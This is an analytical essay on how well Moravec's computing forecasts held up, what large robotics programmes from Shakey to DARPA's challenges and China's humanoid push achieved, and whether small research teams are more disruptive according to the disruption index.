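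The less hopeful forecasts were much more accurate. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion operations a second and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a draft chapter he put online. Supercomputers had therefore reached 10¹² within a couple of years of the date he had given two decades before. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a desktop graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999. By its specifications it does about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Allowing for inflation, $1,999 is about what $1,000 was worth in the late 1990s, so this target was met some five years early, ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer.

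A robot that runs on a battery needs a processor that uses less power. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a processor for humanoids, does about 2,070 trillion operations a second, according to the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet. That is nominally 20 times Moravec's highest estimate of the brain's computing power. Nvidia launched the developer kit in August 2025 at $3,499.

The comparison overstates the chip's performance. Nvidia's figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and applies only when the chip can skip many multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Moravec's unit was an instruction such as adding two ten-digit numbers, and a ten-digit number takes more than 30 bits. Thor performs roughly 8 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, about a twelfth of 10¹⁴.

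Neither figure converts exactly into Moravec's units. Many neural networks work well with very low-precision numbers, and detecting an edge in an image doesn't take ten digits of precision. But the two ways of counting differ by a factor of about 250, which corresponds to 12 years on Moravec's price curve. At Thor's price, a robot could have had as much computing power as a brain in about 2019 by the generous count. The strict count moves that date to about 2031.

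### The robots did not

Moravec also predicted in Scientific American that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with lizard-like minds running at 20,000 MIPS. Owners would be able to program them for almost any simple chore, such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering parcels and taking out the rubbish.

This forecast was wrong, and a shortage of computing cannot explain why. A few expensive desktop computers already had 50,000 MIPS in 2008. Even by the strict count, Thor has about 400 times the lizard's computing power, but still no person-sized robot can do almost every simple chore. Specialised machines do some of the jobs on the list. Moravec has owned several generations of robot vacuum cleaner, and Huxiu reports that his latest, a Roborock, is the first to meet the hopes he had in the 1980s.

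The predicted date for the lizard has also kept moving. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec expected that a thousandfold rise in computing power over the next decade would make reptile-like robots possible. In 2003 he wrote "perhaps by 2020". The 2008 article gives 2010, probably because it updates one he published in 1999. Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, now expects humanoids to do 80% of household tasks within ten years, Parkiet reports.

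Moravec's estimate of the computing power required also rose. In 2003 he was convinced that the brainpower of a guppy, which he put at about 1,000 MIPS, would be enough to guide a working robot reliably through unfamiliar places. In 2008 he was still convinced that a guppy's brainpower would be enough, but he now put it at 10,000 MIPS. Each figure matched the power of an ordinary personal computer at the time. This doesn't show that he adjusted the number on purpose, and his estimate of the mass of a guppy's brain had also risen, from 0.01 to 0.1 grams. But if the estimated requirement rises as fast as computers improve, it can't be used to predict a date.

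Moravec's forecast for 2040, "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being", is still open. The intellectual part looks much more likely than it did in 2008, because software now matches or beats people at a good deal of mental work. The freely moving part depends on more than the price of computing. Moravec thought that robot bodies were already adequate and lacked only a brain, but people who build robots today still say that the hands aren't good enough.

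Moravec himself judges his forecast more kindly. His 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that machines would overtake the brain in about forty years, which Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) dates to 2028. In 2026, after many years of refusing interviews, Moravec, who is 77, told the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans of New York magazine that things were broadly on track and would not take much longer. Infobae also reports that Kagan-Kans considered the method crude, the estimate of the brain doubtful, and the growth of computing power uneven. Kagan-Kans still thought that the emphasis on computing power was brilliant and that the prediction had ended up on target. That seems about right for software, but it is too generous for robots.

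### Were ideas the bottleneck?

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and supervised Moravec's doctorate, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The absence of a robot with a lizard's intelligence would therefore not have surprised him.

McCarthy answered Moravec's essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw "no guarantee that the current ideas in artificial intelligence are adequate", even with a billion times the computing power. He thought a well-programmed computer of the day might achieve human-level intelligence, but conceded that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

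One of McCarthy's strongest objections was that if speed were the only problem, a slow computer should be able to see, only slowly. Moravec had estimated that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image, and that the laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds for each operation. A whole image should take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine would need only about nine hours, so Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture. He couldn't, because nobody knew which operations to apply.

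Moravec's essay offers a partial reply, that computing power helps people find the ideas. He compared AI with early aviation, where engineers learned most about lift and turbulence after they had an engine strong enough to get a bad aeroplane off the ground. When a program takes two days to process an image, a researcher can test it on only about 200 images a year. By Moravec's figures, human vision processes that many in 20 seconds. He also thought McCarthy's position was much weaker for perception than for reasoning. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, he called the idea that hardware was already sufficient "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second.

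Later events partly supported both of them. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer-vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing clever network structures by hand. In early 2021 a simple system outperformed those designs because it used vastly more computing in training, and the researcher came to agree with Moravec. But using that much computing also required an idea that Moravec had missed. Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec told New York magazine that they had looked to him like a cargo cult, a copy of something its makers did not understand. He had expected engineers to design a robot's mental abilities module by module.

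Moravec's estimate also leaves out training, because it covers only the computing needed to run a finished mind. The largest language models have taken roughly 10²⁶ operations to train, which would take a computer running at 10¹⁴ operations a second about 30,000 years. A robot maker can spread the cost of training over thousands of robots, but somebody has to pay it before the first one works.

Better algorithms also change how much time money buys. Suppose that they cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* each year. The price of that ability then falls by a factor of *ra*, and a budget *B* times larger buys only

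log *B* / log(*ra*) years.

If computing gets a hundred times cheaper per decade, spending ten times as much on computers brings the date forward by five years. If algorithms also become three times more efficient every year (a number chosen for illustration), the same spending brings it forward by only about a year and a half. A sponsor could also pay more people to look for better algorithms, but ideas have no price curve from which to calculate the time saved.

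## What did large robot programmes achieve?

Large robot programmes have usually missed their stated goals, but some trained people and produced tools that later robots depended on. The best-documented case is the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot that the Pentagon's research agency paid for in the 1980s. The agency wanted it to drive 50 km on roads by 1990, but cancelled it in 1988. In 2005, five driverless vehicles crossed 212 km of desert. A university that had supplied software for the cancelled robot built two of the five, and one of its former professors led the winning team. It is hard to say when the desert crossing would have happened without the earlier money.

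### Shakey and the British cuts

From 1966 to 1972 the Pentagon agency ARPA, now DARPA, paid the Stanford Research Institute to build Shakey, the robot that *Life* magazine made famous. The institute wanted a machine that could work out for itself how to carry out a command. In an example from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a researcher told Shakey to push a small block off a larger one, and its software planned to find a wedge, push it into place as a ramp, roll up it and push the small block off.

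Shakey could do this only indoors, among a few plain blocks. Each move of a few metres took about an hour, most of it spent processing images. Its builders cared most about planning and left vision to research assistants. The National Research Council thinks they should have given vision priority over planning, because what a robot can do depends mainly on what it can see.

Shakey did not lead directly to a useful robot, but its team invented A*, a method of finding the shortest route through a network. Programmers still use A* in video games and route planners.

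Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill found that the field had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and was particularly dismissive of work on robots. Methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council cut its support, and AI research shrank to a handful of universities. Edinburgh lost much of its robotics funding just as its researchers got their robot, Freddy, to assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

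Large public funding for AI returned to Britain in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort in computing. The cuts that followed the Lighthill report ten years earlier can't be the main reason Britain had no general-purpose robot by then, because countries that had kept spending didn't have one either. The cuts probably did more damage to the supply of trained people.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

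DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in October 1983, partly in response to a national computing programme in Japan. In its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), the agency estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. By 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion on the programme, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding.

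Two officials disagreed from the start about how to run the programme. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to support research on chips, computers and AI, and then see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture. He added three military applications meant to spur the research: an assistant for fighter pilots, a planning system for naval commanders and a self-driving vehicle.

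DARPA imagined a scout that could cross 50 km of country and reach 60 km/h. It estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The scout's computers also had to fit in a space no bigger than a large fridge. Clinton Kelly, who planned the applications, asked vision researchers what timetable was reasonable. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". After they objected, Kelly settled for a slower schedule that they still considered too hard.

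DARPA spent only a small part of the Strategic Computing money on the robot itself. In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a contract worth $10.6 million over 42 months. The first phase eventually cost over $13 million, about 1.3% of what DARPA spent on the whole programme. Separate contracts paid for vision research at universities and companies. Strategic Computing was mostly a computing programme, although people sometimes cite it as a billion-dollar attempt to build intelligent robots.

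*Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) listed a target for every year to 1990. The 1990 target was 50 km/h on roads, down from 80 km/h in the 1983 plan.

| Year | Target, as of October 1985 | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h, with no obstacles | 1 km at about 3 km/h in May; 2 km at 10 km/h later in the year |
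| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding fixed objects | 4 km at 10 km/h |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route it planned itself | Several kilometres of rough country at 3.5 to 5 km/h; on the road, up to 20 km/h, and slower around plastic dustbins |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | Not attempted |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h | Not attempted |
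| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of road at up to 50 km/h | Not attempted |

The Good Science Project's account of the programme states that the vehicle hit its numerical benchmarks in the early demonstrations. It did pass each one, but some had been postponed. The top speed and obstacle avoidance it showed on the road in November 1987 were listed in 1985 as goals for 1986.

The cross-country runs were more impressive, since no robot had intentionally driven off-road before. But according to the National Research Council, the engineers chose routes without obstacles too small for the robot to detect, meaning those under about two or three feet high. Even so, the robot completed only about three-quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h, two to three times the robot's speed.

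### How the deadlines displaced research

The first demonstration took place near Denver in May 1985. A video camera filmed the road, and a computer found the road's edges, calculated points along the centre and plotted a path through them. Other software steered the vehicle along it. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds and produced 238 models of the road, about one every four metres. It often moved faster than it could process images, so the rules let it drive blind for up to a quarter of the way.

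DARPA said that this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 1977 Japanese vehicle that followed white lines at up to 30 km/h using specialised hardware.

Late in 1984, DARPA added this demonstration to the schedule, setting it six months before what had originally been the first one, so Martin Marietta bought parts off the shelf. University and company researchers were supposed to supply the advanced vision software, but they were the last to get contracts. MIT got its contract in August 1985, three months after the demonstration, and three other groups signed theirs well into 1986.

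Detecting the road was harder than anyone had expected. Roland and Shiman recount that low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac interfered with the vehicle's vision system, as did shadows, repair patches and dirt left by heavy vehicles. The University of Maryland, which supplied the road-following software, wrote several programs in turn. The first sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat. The third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

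Martin Marietta always had a demonstration a few months away, so it used whatever would work in the next one. One company's obstacle-avoidance program worked on the test road but was too specialised to try out in a car park. The engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. DARPA had also intended the vehicle as a shared test bed for other researchers' software, but there was little time for that. The company's computers didn't run the researchers' usual operating system, and for years they had no connection to ARPANET, the network the researchers used.

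Chuck Thorpe, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". Dan Shapiro, who worked on route planning, saw a similar problem in how contractors won the work. Shapiro (2008), in *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, recalls a 300-page proposal that covered the problem, the company and the management plan but left out the technical approach. Shapiro also told the sponsor that DARPA had just spent $200,000 to learn that "roads are a good idea", after demonstrating a program that kept making long detours to use a road.

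On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's most successful road demonstration, DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the yearly targets and kept the vehicle as a test bed, at $3–4 million a year, but few researchers wanted to use it. The army had no requirement for a robot scout. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

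### Failure or investment?

The project failed to meet its own targets. Salisbury (2020) writes in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that Strategic Computing as a whole "over-promised and under-delivered". Roland and Shiman are harsher about the vehicle, which they think stifled the technology it was meant to advance.

Carnegie Mellon's work is the main reason to call the programme an investment. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had worried from the beginning that Martin Marietta would be too busy to test new ideas, so he arranged for the university to have its own vehicle. In *Autonomous Land Vehicle Project at CMU*, Kanade, Thorpe and Whittaker (1986) planned to build research vehicles, use experimental computers and write software for reasoning about what the robot perceived. The result was Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with room for computers and graduate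 students. The university had offered to build two for under $1.2 million, but budget cuts left it with one.

Carnegie Mellon's Navlab had no yearly speed target, so its builders could try methods that were too slow or unreliable to show to Congress. It first drove at ten centimetres a second. By 1986 Carnegie Mellon was sending software back to Martin Marietta.

The biggest advance came from a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, who in 1988 described a neural network called ALVINN. Engineers had been writing and adjusting road-finding rules by hand. ALVINN learned to steer from examples of a person driving, and in doing so learned which features of the image mattered. By 1991 it had driven at over 80 km/h, the speed in DARPA's original plan for 1990, though only by following roads. In 1995 a successor, RALPH, steered a car for 98% of a trip across the United States to San Diego, while people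 worked the accelerator and brakes.

DARPA funded the most important work, but its plan had not predicted what would succeed. Roland and Shiman point out that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. The useful decision was to give a good team a vehicle and several years without a deadline.

DARPA's estimate of the computing power needed was also wrong. Robot vehicles had about 100 million instructions a second when the project ended, a hundredth or less of what DARPA thought they needed. At the pace that Moravec measured for the 1990s, computers would have taken another seven to ten years to close that gap, so better management could not have produced them by 1990. ALVINN could follow roads without them because a better method made up for much of the missing power, but this was not true of avoiding obstacles in open country.

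The rest of Strategic Computing did better. Speech recognition met its targets, and the navy's planning software cut some jobs from 15 hours to 90 minutes, according to the Good Science Project. Vision did worst, as Moravec's paradox would predict. Since the same agency ran all of these projects, the difference in results suggests that bad management was not the vehicle's only problem.

### Prizes in the desert

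In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA responded by offering a prize of $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross the Mojave Desert on its own. Buntz (2025), in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*, gives the results. In March 2004 no vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck on a rock after 7.5 miles (12 km). DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. 23 teams competed over 132 miles (212 km), and five vehicles finished. Stanford's car Stanley won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 31 km/h.

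DARPA gave the teams a corridor of satellite coordinates to follow, so Stanley, unlike the older robot, did not have to choose its route. The coordinates alone were not enough to drive safely, so Stanley also used laser scanners to find the safe part of the track. At a mountain pass near the finish, driving 66 cm further to the left would have sent the car over the edge in many places.

The third contest, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, was held at a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles (97 km) of streets, obeying traffic rules among other robots and human-driven cars. Eleven teams reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize, ahead of Stanford.

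Like those in Denver, these contests were demonstrations with deadlines, so deadlines alone can't explain the Autonomous Land Vehicle's problems. One difference is that DARPA could tolerate a failure. When every vehicle broke down in 2004, nobody had a contract to lose, and the agency offered more money. Another is that Martin Marietta had one vehicle and one chance at each target, while in 2005 DARPA had 23 teams with different designs and needed only one of them to finish.

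The contests also changed where people worked. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started the project that became Waymo. Carnegie Mellon alumni helped start the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the races and then built a spinning laser scanner that cost $75,000 and became the industry's standard sensor. The army fell far short of having a third of its combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

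The prizes paid for only the last step of development, so they understate the total cost. Carnegie Mellon had held DARPA contracts for robot vehicles since the 1980s. William "Red" Whittaker, whose laboratory had built Navlab, led its desert team, which came second and third in 2005. Thrun, whose team won, had been a professor there until 2003. The top three places therefore all went to people from one university that DARPA had supported for two decades. The teams and their sponsors also spent a good deal of their own money.

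The team that finished fourth was an exception. It came from an insurance company in Louisiana and had no such history, but it could buy laser scanners, satellite receivers and fast computers that other people had spent years developing. By 2005 an outsider with some engineering skill could enter, which was hardly possible in 1985 however much money they had.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Nobody observed the same years without these programmes, and the comparisons that do exist are imperfect.

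While Martin Marietta was preparing for its demonstrations, a group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove a van along the autobahn at up to 100 km/h. By 1989 its system used 12 small computers, each following one patch of the image, and together they ran about 120 million instructions a second. The National Research Council notes that puddles, shadows and dirt could confuse the system and that it did not detect obstacles. Even so, fast road-following did not depend on DARPA. But the group was itself part of a large programme from 1987, when it joined Prometheus, a research project run by European carmakers. The group also did not attempt rough country, where the American robot was first.

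In the early 2000s, *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the US standards institute NIST, extrapolated from army trials of robot vehicles. It estimated that intelligent driving on roads would take new sensors and "another fifteen calendar years of work at the current level of effort". That points to the late 2010s, close to 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix. But the level of effort rose after the desert races, as companies put billions of dollars into self-driving cars.

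The date the cars arrived does not show how much time those billions saved. They saved almost none if NIST was right about the pace at the old level of effort, but they may have saved decades if NIST was much too optimistic.

John Alic reached a similar conclusion about Strategic Computing in *Computer technology*, a 2003 review in Issues in Science and Technology. Alic thought no one could know what the programme would have produced if DARPA had kept to its original plan, and that calling the whole programme a failure was misleading. That seems fair, though the same uncertainty applies to claims of success. Carnegie Mellon's work on robot vehicles began before Navlab, and its researchers might have found other sponsors. Statistical studies, which compare many grants, deal with this problem better than any single history can.

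### Humanoids in Japan and helpers at Google

Japan's industry ministry ran the Humanoid Robotics Project from 1998 to 2003, with Hirochika Inoue of the University of Tokyo as its leader. The project aimed to find useful work for humanoids. Instead of designing a new robot, it bought and adapted one from Honda, which had been developing walking machines privately since 1986. Researchers could then work on jobs such as inspecting industrial plants, looking after patients and driving diggers, without each group having to solve walking again.

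At the end of the project, its partners built HRP-2, a new robot about the height of a small adult that could lie down and get up again. The programme had promised useful workers, but none of the planned jobs became a business. It was still a modest success, because laboratories in Japan and France used HRP-2 and the project's simulation software for research for many years.

When reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, no humanoid robot was ready to enter the reactor buildings. The first robots to go in were American PackBots, small tracked machines that people drove by remote control.

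The disaster prompted DARPA to hold another contest, the Robotics Challenge. In the 2015 final, 23 robots had to complete eight tasks, which included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. Many fell over. Three completed all eight, and a South Korean team won $2 million by doing so in just under 45 minutes. Operators guided the robots over a deliberately unreliable radio link, so the contest tested a mixture of teleoperation and autonomy. Unlike the desert races, it did not lead to a commercial service within a few years.

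Companies have also abandoned large efforts. In 2016 Alphabet, Google's parent, began a project to build a robot helper for offices and homes, which later became Everyday Robots. At its height, more than 100 wheeled, one-armed robots wiped tables, sorted rubbish and opened doors in Google's offices. Alphabet closed the project in early 2023 while cutting costs across the company. Some of the robots and staff moved to Google's research groups. Data from the robots had already helped train some of the first robot foundation models, which are neural networks that learn from broad data and then control robots in particular tasks.

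The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | Goal | Money | Who did the work | Result at the end | Later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey, 1966–1972 | A robot that plans its own actions | ARPA funding | One laboratory | Moved blocks in prepared rooms | Planning and route-finding software |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, 1984–1988 | A scout that drives itself on and off roads | Over $13 million for the first phase, plus vision research | One main contractor, with universities and other companies | Up to 20 km/h on roads and 5 km/h off them | Navlab's early work and the first off-road tests |
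| Desert and urban challenges, 2004–2007 | Driverless travel across a desert, then in a mock city | Top prizes of $1–2 million | Competing teams | Five vehicles finished in 2005 and six in 2007 | People and sensors for self-driving cars |
| Humanoid Robotics Project, 1998–2003 | Useful work for humanoids | Public funding | Government institute, universities and companies | HRP-2, with no commercial use | A shared research robot and simulator |
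| Everyday Robots, 2016–2023 | A helper for offices and homes | Undisclosed | One company | Over 100 robots doing simple office chores | Data and staff for robot foundation models |

None of these programmes ended with a product in regular use. The challenges came closest, and the technology they needed was also more mature when they started than it was for the other programmes. A prize can bring forward the last few years of work on driving once sensors and computers are good enough. Copying the format for household robots is risky because nobody knows whether robot hands have reached that stage.

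### Programmes running now

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £57 million Robot Dexterity programme that concentrates on hardware, including better motors, touch sensors and hands. Many companies are instead trying to get more out of existing hands with better software. ARIA's budget is small compared with what those companies spend, but the programme addresses the part that Brooks and Walter both consider weakest. A better motor or touch sensor would be useful to robot makers even if the programme never produced a complete robot.

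Japan's Moonshot programme, which began in 2020 with roughly ¥100 billion for all its goals together, has a much more distant target. It aims to develop robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and "act alongside human beings". It would be difficult to judge whether this had been achieved, since some robots arguably do a little of each already. A more concrete project within the programme is AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid that researchers at Waseda University showed in early 2025. It can roll a person onto their side, as a carer does to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. Its developers expected it to be ready for care homes in about 2030, at a price of at least ¥10 million.

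China's support is far larger and harder to add up. In 2023 its industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and a globally competitive industry by 2027. In 2025 the government announced a venture fund intended to raise about 1 trillion yuan (some $140 billion) over 20 years for robots, but the fund also covers AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields. Cities and provinces have their own funds, and public purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from under 5 million yuan in 2023 to more than 200 million in 2024.

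Unlike DARPA's, China's programme supports many competing manufacturers and gives them early customers, so it may well make robots cheaper even if it does little to make them more capable. In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that the country had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, many with very similar products.

This support also includes public competitions, which carry the same risk as the demonstrations in Denver. The handless robots that sprinted at the August 2026 games are one example.

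## Do small research groups make the breakthroughs?

Small groups started several important lines of work in robotics. ALVINN, for example, came from one graduate student, not from DARPA's main contractor. It is much less clear that small groups are better at making breakthroughs in general. The best-known statistics in favour of funding many small teams come from a 2019 study of papers, patents and software. Engineering and computer science, the fields closest to robotics, were exceptions to its main result, and other researchers have disputed its measure, data and conclusion.

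### Scoring a breakthrough

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) collected records of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects to distinguish two kinds of success that a citation count cannot separate. Researchers cite some new papers in place of the older work behind them, and others along with it.

The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised for patents, turns this difference into a number between −1 and 1:

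*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only the references. Then *D* = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. Researchers call a paper with a positive score disruptive and one with a negative score developmental.

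Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, which scored 0.86, introduced a model of self-organised criticality, the way a sandpile builds up by itself until it is always close to an avalanche. The other described how to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted in the 1920s. It scored −0.58, though the work won a Nobel Prize.

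As teams grew from one member to 50, average disruption fell steadily, by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among papers by single authors, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. Still, more than nine in ten solo papers were outside that top group. Works without citations have no disruption score, so the main results cover fewer works than the widely quoted total, with about 24 million papers, 2.5 million patents and only 26,900 software projects.

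Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist to test whether small teams simply attract more original people. Disruption still fell as the team grew, and they concluded that most of the effect appears when the same people move between small and large teams. This is the study's best evidence, but it does not hold the project constant. A physicist may work out a strange idea alone and then join 50 colleagues to make a difficult measurement, in which case the problem would determine both the team size and the disruption score.

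The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, with engineering and computer science as the only consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, while their database of papers covers only journals. This plausibly explains the exceptions, but it also means the study left out much of the research on robots.

### Is the small-team advantage real?

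The index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the new paper in the example had also cited a famous textbook that 900 other papers cite. Those papers would count toward *n*ₖ, and *D* would fall from 0.4 to 40/1,000, or 0.04, even though the new paper's idea was the same.

Reference lists have grown longer. The average paper in *Nature* cited 7 works in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). Teams grew over the same period, so a comparison that ignores list length could mistake its effect for an effect of team size. To test the effect of list length, Petersen and colleagues used articles from the journal PNAS, which let authors choose a longer, online-only format. The longer articles averaged 57 references, against 41 for the rest, but had about as many authors and citations. Their disruption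 scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers, controlling for the numbers of references and citations. Papers with 25 authors were slightly more disruptive than papers with two, by 0.09 standard deviations, a difference so small that the researchers regard it as noise.

A small difference in score can produce a fall of 70 percentile points because most papers have almost the same score. *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) explains that *n*ₖ is usually so large that it pushes scores close to zero. In the 2019 study, review articles had an average score of −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, and the papers they reviewed had an average of 0.0008, at the 77th.

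In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years after publication, which is too short because papers by small teams tend to attract attention late. They reproduced the advantage for large teams with a five-year window, but found that it became an advantage for small teams at about ten years. They got the same reversal when they scored a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and again after twenty. This answers one objection well, but it does not make the effect large. The need for a longer window also means that nobody can yet use the index to judge the robot-learning papers of the 2020s.

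Missing data cause a different problem. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, looked up 100 papers that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of them did cite earlier work. They were disputing a claim that science as a whole has become less disruptive since 1945. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defend that claim in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They found that the decline remains when papers with no recorded references are excluded, and that Holst's data included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Items like these often have a single author, so unless researchers remove them, they could make solo work look more disruptive than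 it is.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, analyzed 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, using only those with complete reference records. They ran 320 versions of the analysis, covering the choices on which Wu's and Petersen's groups had differed. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. They then kept the 60 versions they could best justify, all of which compared papers by the same author and waited at least ten years before measuring disruption. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these.

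The effect of team size was tiny, however. On average, a team of seven scored about 0.05 standard deviations lower on disruption than a team of two. The gap between a typical author and one who just made the most disruptive 10% was 0.3 standard deviations. A sponsor who wanted disruptive work would do better to look at who is on a team than at how many people are on it. Only about 1% of these papers were in engineering, so this is indirect evidence about robotics.

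### The dispute in 2026

Huang and Xie reopened the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, a study of 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the lists were about as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They acknowledge that deleting references changes the data in other ways too, so they also designed a new measure, which scores a paper against one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the measure was much better than *D* at picking out papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours.

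Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They applied the new measure to the condensate paper, which had built on an earlier success with a different element, and its score went from −0.55 to +0.61. The change is partly due to arithmetic. Suppose 80 papers cite a new paper and only 30 cite one of its references. At most 30 papers can cite both, so at least 50 cite the new paper without that reference, and the score for the pair has to be positive. Most references are obscure, and their scores outweigh those of the few famous ones on which the new paper may really depend.

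This is a serious problem for the new measure. A paper with many citations will get a high score almost automatically, which would help explain why the measure identifies prizewinners so well. Papers by larger teams also tend to get more citations, so citation counts could also explain the apparent advantage of large teams.

The reply supports only part of the 2019 claim. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that papers by teams were more likely than papers by single authors to be among the 5% with the lowest *D*. This is evidence that teams do more of the work that strongly develops earlier ideas, but not that small teams do more of the work that overturns them.

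Both sides also have to decide how much disruption matters. Lin and colleagues found that 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers had negative scores, so a developmental paper can be very important. In an earlier paper, *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu argued that *D* mainly captures whether a paper replaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. A paper introducing a robot hand that worked like today's hands but lasted ten times as long would probably get a low score, but that hand might do more for household robots than a completely new design.

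### Four robots that began small

The origins of particular robots are easier to relate to money than an average over millions of papers. The table gives four well-known cases.

| Advance | Who began it | Money at the start | What larger organisations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legged machines that balance by moving, early 1980s | Marc Raibert's laboratory; six authors on its 1983 report | DARPA funding | Outdoor power, sensors, manufacturing and customer support |
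| Small planetary rovers, 1989 | Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn, then a small NASA project | University and NASA research funds | A spacecraft, a landing system and mission control; about $25 million for the rover and roughly ten times that for the mission |
| A cheap electric quadruped, by 2016 | Wang Xingxing, a master's student | A student's budget, then about 2 million yuan from an investor to start a company | Volume production and, by 2025, about 1,000 staff |
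| ALOHA, a two-armed system for recording and learning tasks, 2023 | Four authors | Under $20,000 of hardware | Far more training data, and robots designed for homes |

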